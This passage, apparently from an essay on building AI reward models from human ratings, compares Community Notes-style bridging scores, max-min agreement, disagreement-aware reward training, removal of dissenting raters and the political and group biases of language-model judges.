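For example, suppose μ and i_u add up to 0.2 for every rater and the model is fitted without penalties. Raters at +1 give one note an average of 0.8, and raters at −1 give it an average of 0. The midpoint of these averages is 0.4, and subtracting 0.2 gives an i_n of 0.2, so the note stays hidden. Both groups give a second note an average of 0.7, so its i_n is 0.5 and it appears. If 90% of raters were at +1, the first note would have the higher plain average, 0.72 compared with 0.7.

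The fitting procedure reinforces this by penalizing large values of i_u and i_n more heavily (0.15) than large viewpoints (0.03), as *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) explains. It therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint where possible, so a note needs support from raters with varied viewpoints to get a high i_n.

This formula is closely related to the distance formula. Expanding the penalty for distance gives

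−λ × (p − o)² = −λp² − λo² + 2λ × p × o

The term −λp² depends only on the text, −λo² depends only on the rater, and the last term is a product of their positions. If ratings follow the distance formula, with 0 as the centre, i_n is therefore quality minus λp². A text loses points for being far from the centre, so cross-group scoring favours texts near the centre, just as a balanced panel does. The centre doesn't have to be politically neutral, because the ratings and the penalties determine where it is.

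An even simpler method, max-min agreement, ranks each item by its support in the group that likes it least. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes its use, alongside the Community Notes method, with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. In the comparison between answers at 0 and +1, the lowest support in any group is 44% for the middle answer and 32% for the answer at +1, so the middle answer wins again. This method gives each group nearly a veto, which makes sense when the aim is a joint statement, but it would also let a small group push an accurate sentence about vaccines far down the ranking.

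Using Community Notes' method on AI answers presents two further obstacles. Developers often have only one to five judgements of each pair, whereas X can wait for more ratings before showing a note. The official version also places viewpoints on a single line, which *Two Fault Lines* (2026) attributes to a concern about overfitting, or mistaking noise for a pattern. If raters are divided over both guns and trust in scientists, one line may not capture both divisions, and some of the remaining disagreement could affect i_n. None of these studies tested the method on a chatbot's reward model.

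### Reward models that represent disagreement

Reward models can also learn how divided people are over a pair of answers. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, did this by asking a language model to judge each training pair ten times. They turned the votes into a margin:

m = |votes for A − 5| / 5

A unanimous vote gives a margin, m, of 1, a 7–3 vote gives 0.4 and an even split gives 0. Training subtracts m from the chosen answer's lead in score before computing the reward model's usual penalty, −ln P. This encourages wider gaps between scores when raters agree and leaves the penalty unchanged when they split evenly.

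To test the method, three people estimated how many out of ten people would prefer each answer in 150 pairs. The correlation between these estimates and the reward model's predictions rose from 0.572 to 0.626 on the 106 pairs where the prompt had several acceptable answers, but barely changed where there was one correct answer (0.802 to 0.799). The results also varied a lot between datasets, with the correlation rising from 0.472 to 0.658 on 25 pairs from PRISM but falling from 0.677 to 0.637 on 25 pairs from another source.

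These gains are modest and were measured on a small test, against three people's guesses about everyone else. Ten votes from a language model are also a weak substitute for votes from ten people. If the model is biased towards gun control, its votes may split 10–0 on a pair that would divide the public, and the margin will then strengthen the bias. Real votes would be better but expensive, and an even split would still give a margin of 0 whether everyone was indifferent or two camps felt strongly.

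Siththaranjan and colleagues' method predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range can be a sign that an answer is divisive. The developer still has to find out who dislikes the answer and decide how to respond.

### Removing raters who disagree

Many developers instead drop raters who often disagree with the majority, which is much cheaper. In the 70–30 pool, raters at −1 usually choose B over the equally good A. A rule that removed anyone who agreed with the majority on less than half of a batch of such pairs would therefore remove nearly all of these raters.

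| | Whole pool | After removing dissenters |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing A | 59% | 73% |
| A's lead in the reward model | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Chance that two raters agree | 52% | 61% |

Removing one political camp's raters increases agreement, so the data look cleaner, but it also nearly triples the lead that A owes to politics. Nobody can then detect the problem by comparing the two camps, because only one is left. Hinckley's rule for discarding judges may have hidden the effect of attitudes in the same way.

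Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging the most extreme 5% of raters on measures such as severity, so that a developer can examine and retrain them. This is safer than automatic removal, but a fixed percentage flags someone even when all the raters are good, and retraining can teach dissenters to hide their opinions. In Ghafouri and colleagues' analysis, removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

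Developers need a way to exclude raters who click at random. A fairer test would use pairs that people on both sides of the issue judge the same way, such as a coherent answer against one that ignores the question. They should then report how many raters on each side failed, and keep the excluded judgements so that others can check whether the result depends on leaving them out.

### Replacing people with model judges

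Language models may seem a good replacement for partisan raters because they have no personal stake in politics. Kotte (2026) tested three small open models on several labelling tasks in *Two Wrongs, No Right*. One task was to decide whether each of 280 tweets was for abortion, against it or neither. Human raters labelled 67.5% of the tweets as against. The table shows how many the models labelled as against under four sets of instructions.

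| Instructions | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 27.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |
| Added language about safety and fairness | 25.0% | 37.1% | 46.1% |
| Told to act as a labelling function | 28.2% | 38.2% | 47.1% |
| Allowed to reason before answering | 29.6% | 53.9% | 40.7% |

All three models moved tweets from "against" to the neutral label, and none of the instructions fixed this. A judge with this bias could rate a one-sided answer as balanced. It would also make public opinion look milder than it is, which would be a serious fault if the raters were meant to provide evidence of what people think.

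The test is limited because two thirds of the tweets belong to one category, so even random mistakes would mostly reduce that category's share, although they wouldn't all go to the neutral label. A set of tweets mostly in favour of abortion would show whether the models mislabel both sides as neutral equally often. The models also have only seven billion parameters each, and labelling a tweet's stance is a different task from choosing the better answer.

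Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, studied larger and more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They used a many-facet Rasch model to place nine language models on the same severity scale as human raters of hate speech. All nine flagged comments more readily than the median human rater. Across a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag fewer comments, which brought them closer to the human raters.

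The models also responded differently depending on whom a comment targeted. Of 126 combinations of model and target group, 82 differed significantly, in the statistical sense, from what the model's overall severity predicted. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. Correcting for severity would not remove these differences, just as it does not remove the bias of human raters who favor one side.

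The layout of the task also affects model judges. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the survey questions, most models became less likely to flag comments, though the change was significant only for the four least capable. Agreement was again a poor guide to quality. The models agreed fairly closely on how violent comments were, but they used the five response options so irregularly that a higher option did not reliably indicate more violence.

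Model judges are not independent of human attitudes either. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) compared how human experts and language models judged the politics of news articles. Sentiment towards Democratic figures shifted both groups' judgements leftwards, and sentiment towards Republican figures shifted them rightwards. Models trained on human writing and preferences could easily have picked up these associations from people. Asking one model a thousand times doesn't help either, since the effective number of raters is 1 if its judgements are perfectly correlated.

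Average results can hide these faults. Zephyr labelled 43.0% of a set of tweets as hate speech, the same share as the human labels. But it had missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the harmless ones, and the two errors cancelled out. Developers would need to test model judges with mirrored pairs, in both orders, and check the results for each political direction separately. This is much easier than testing people, because a model can judge thousands of pairs, and one version doesn't affect its judgement of the mirrored one unless someone shows it both.
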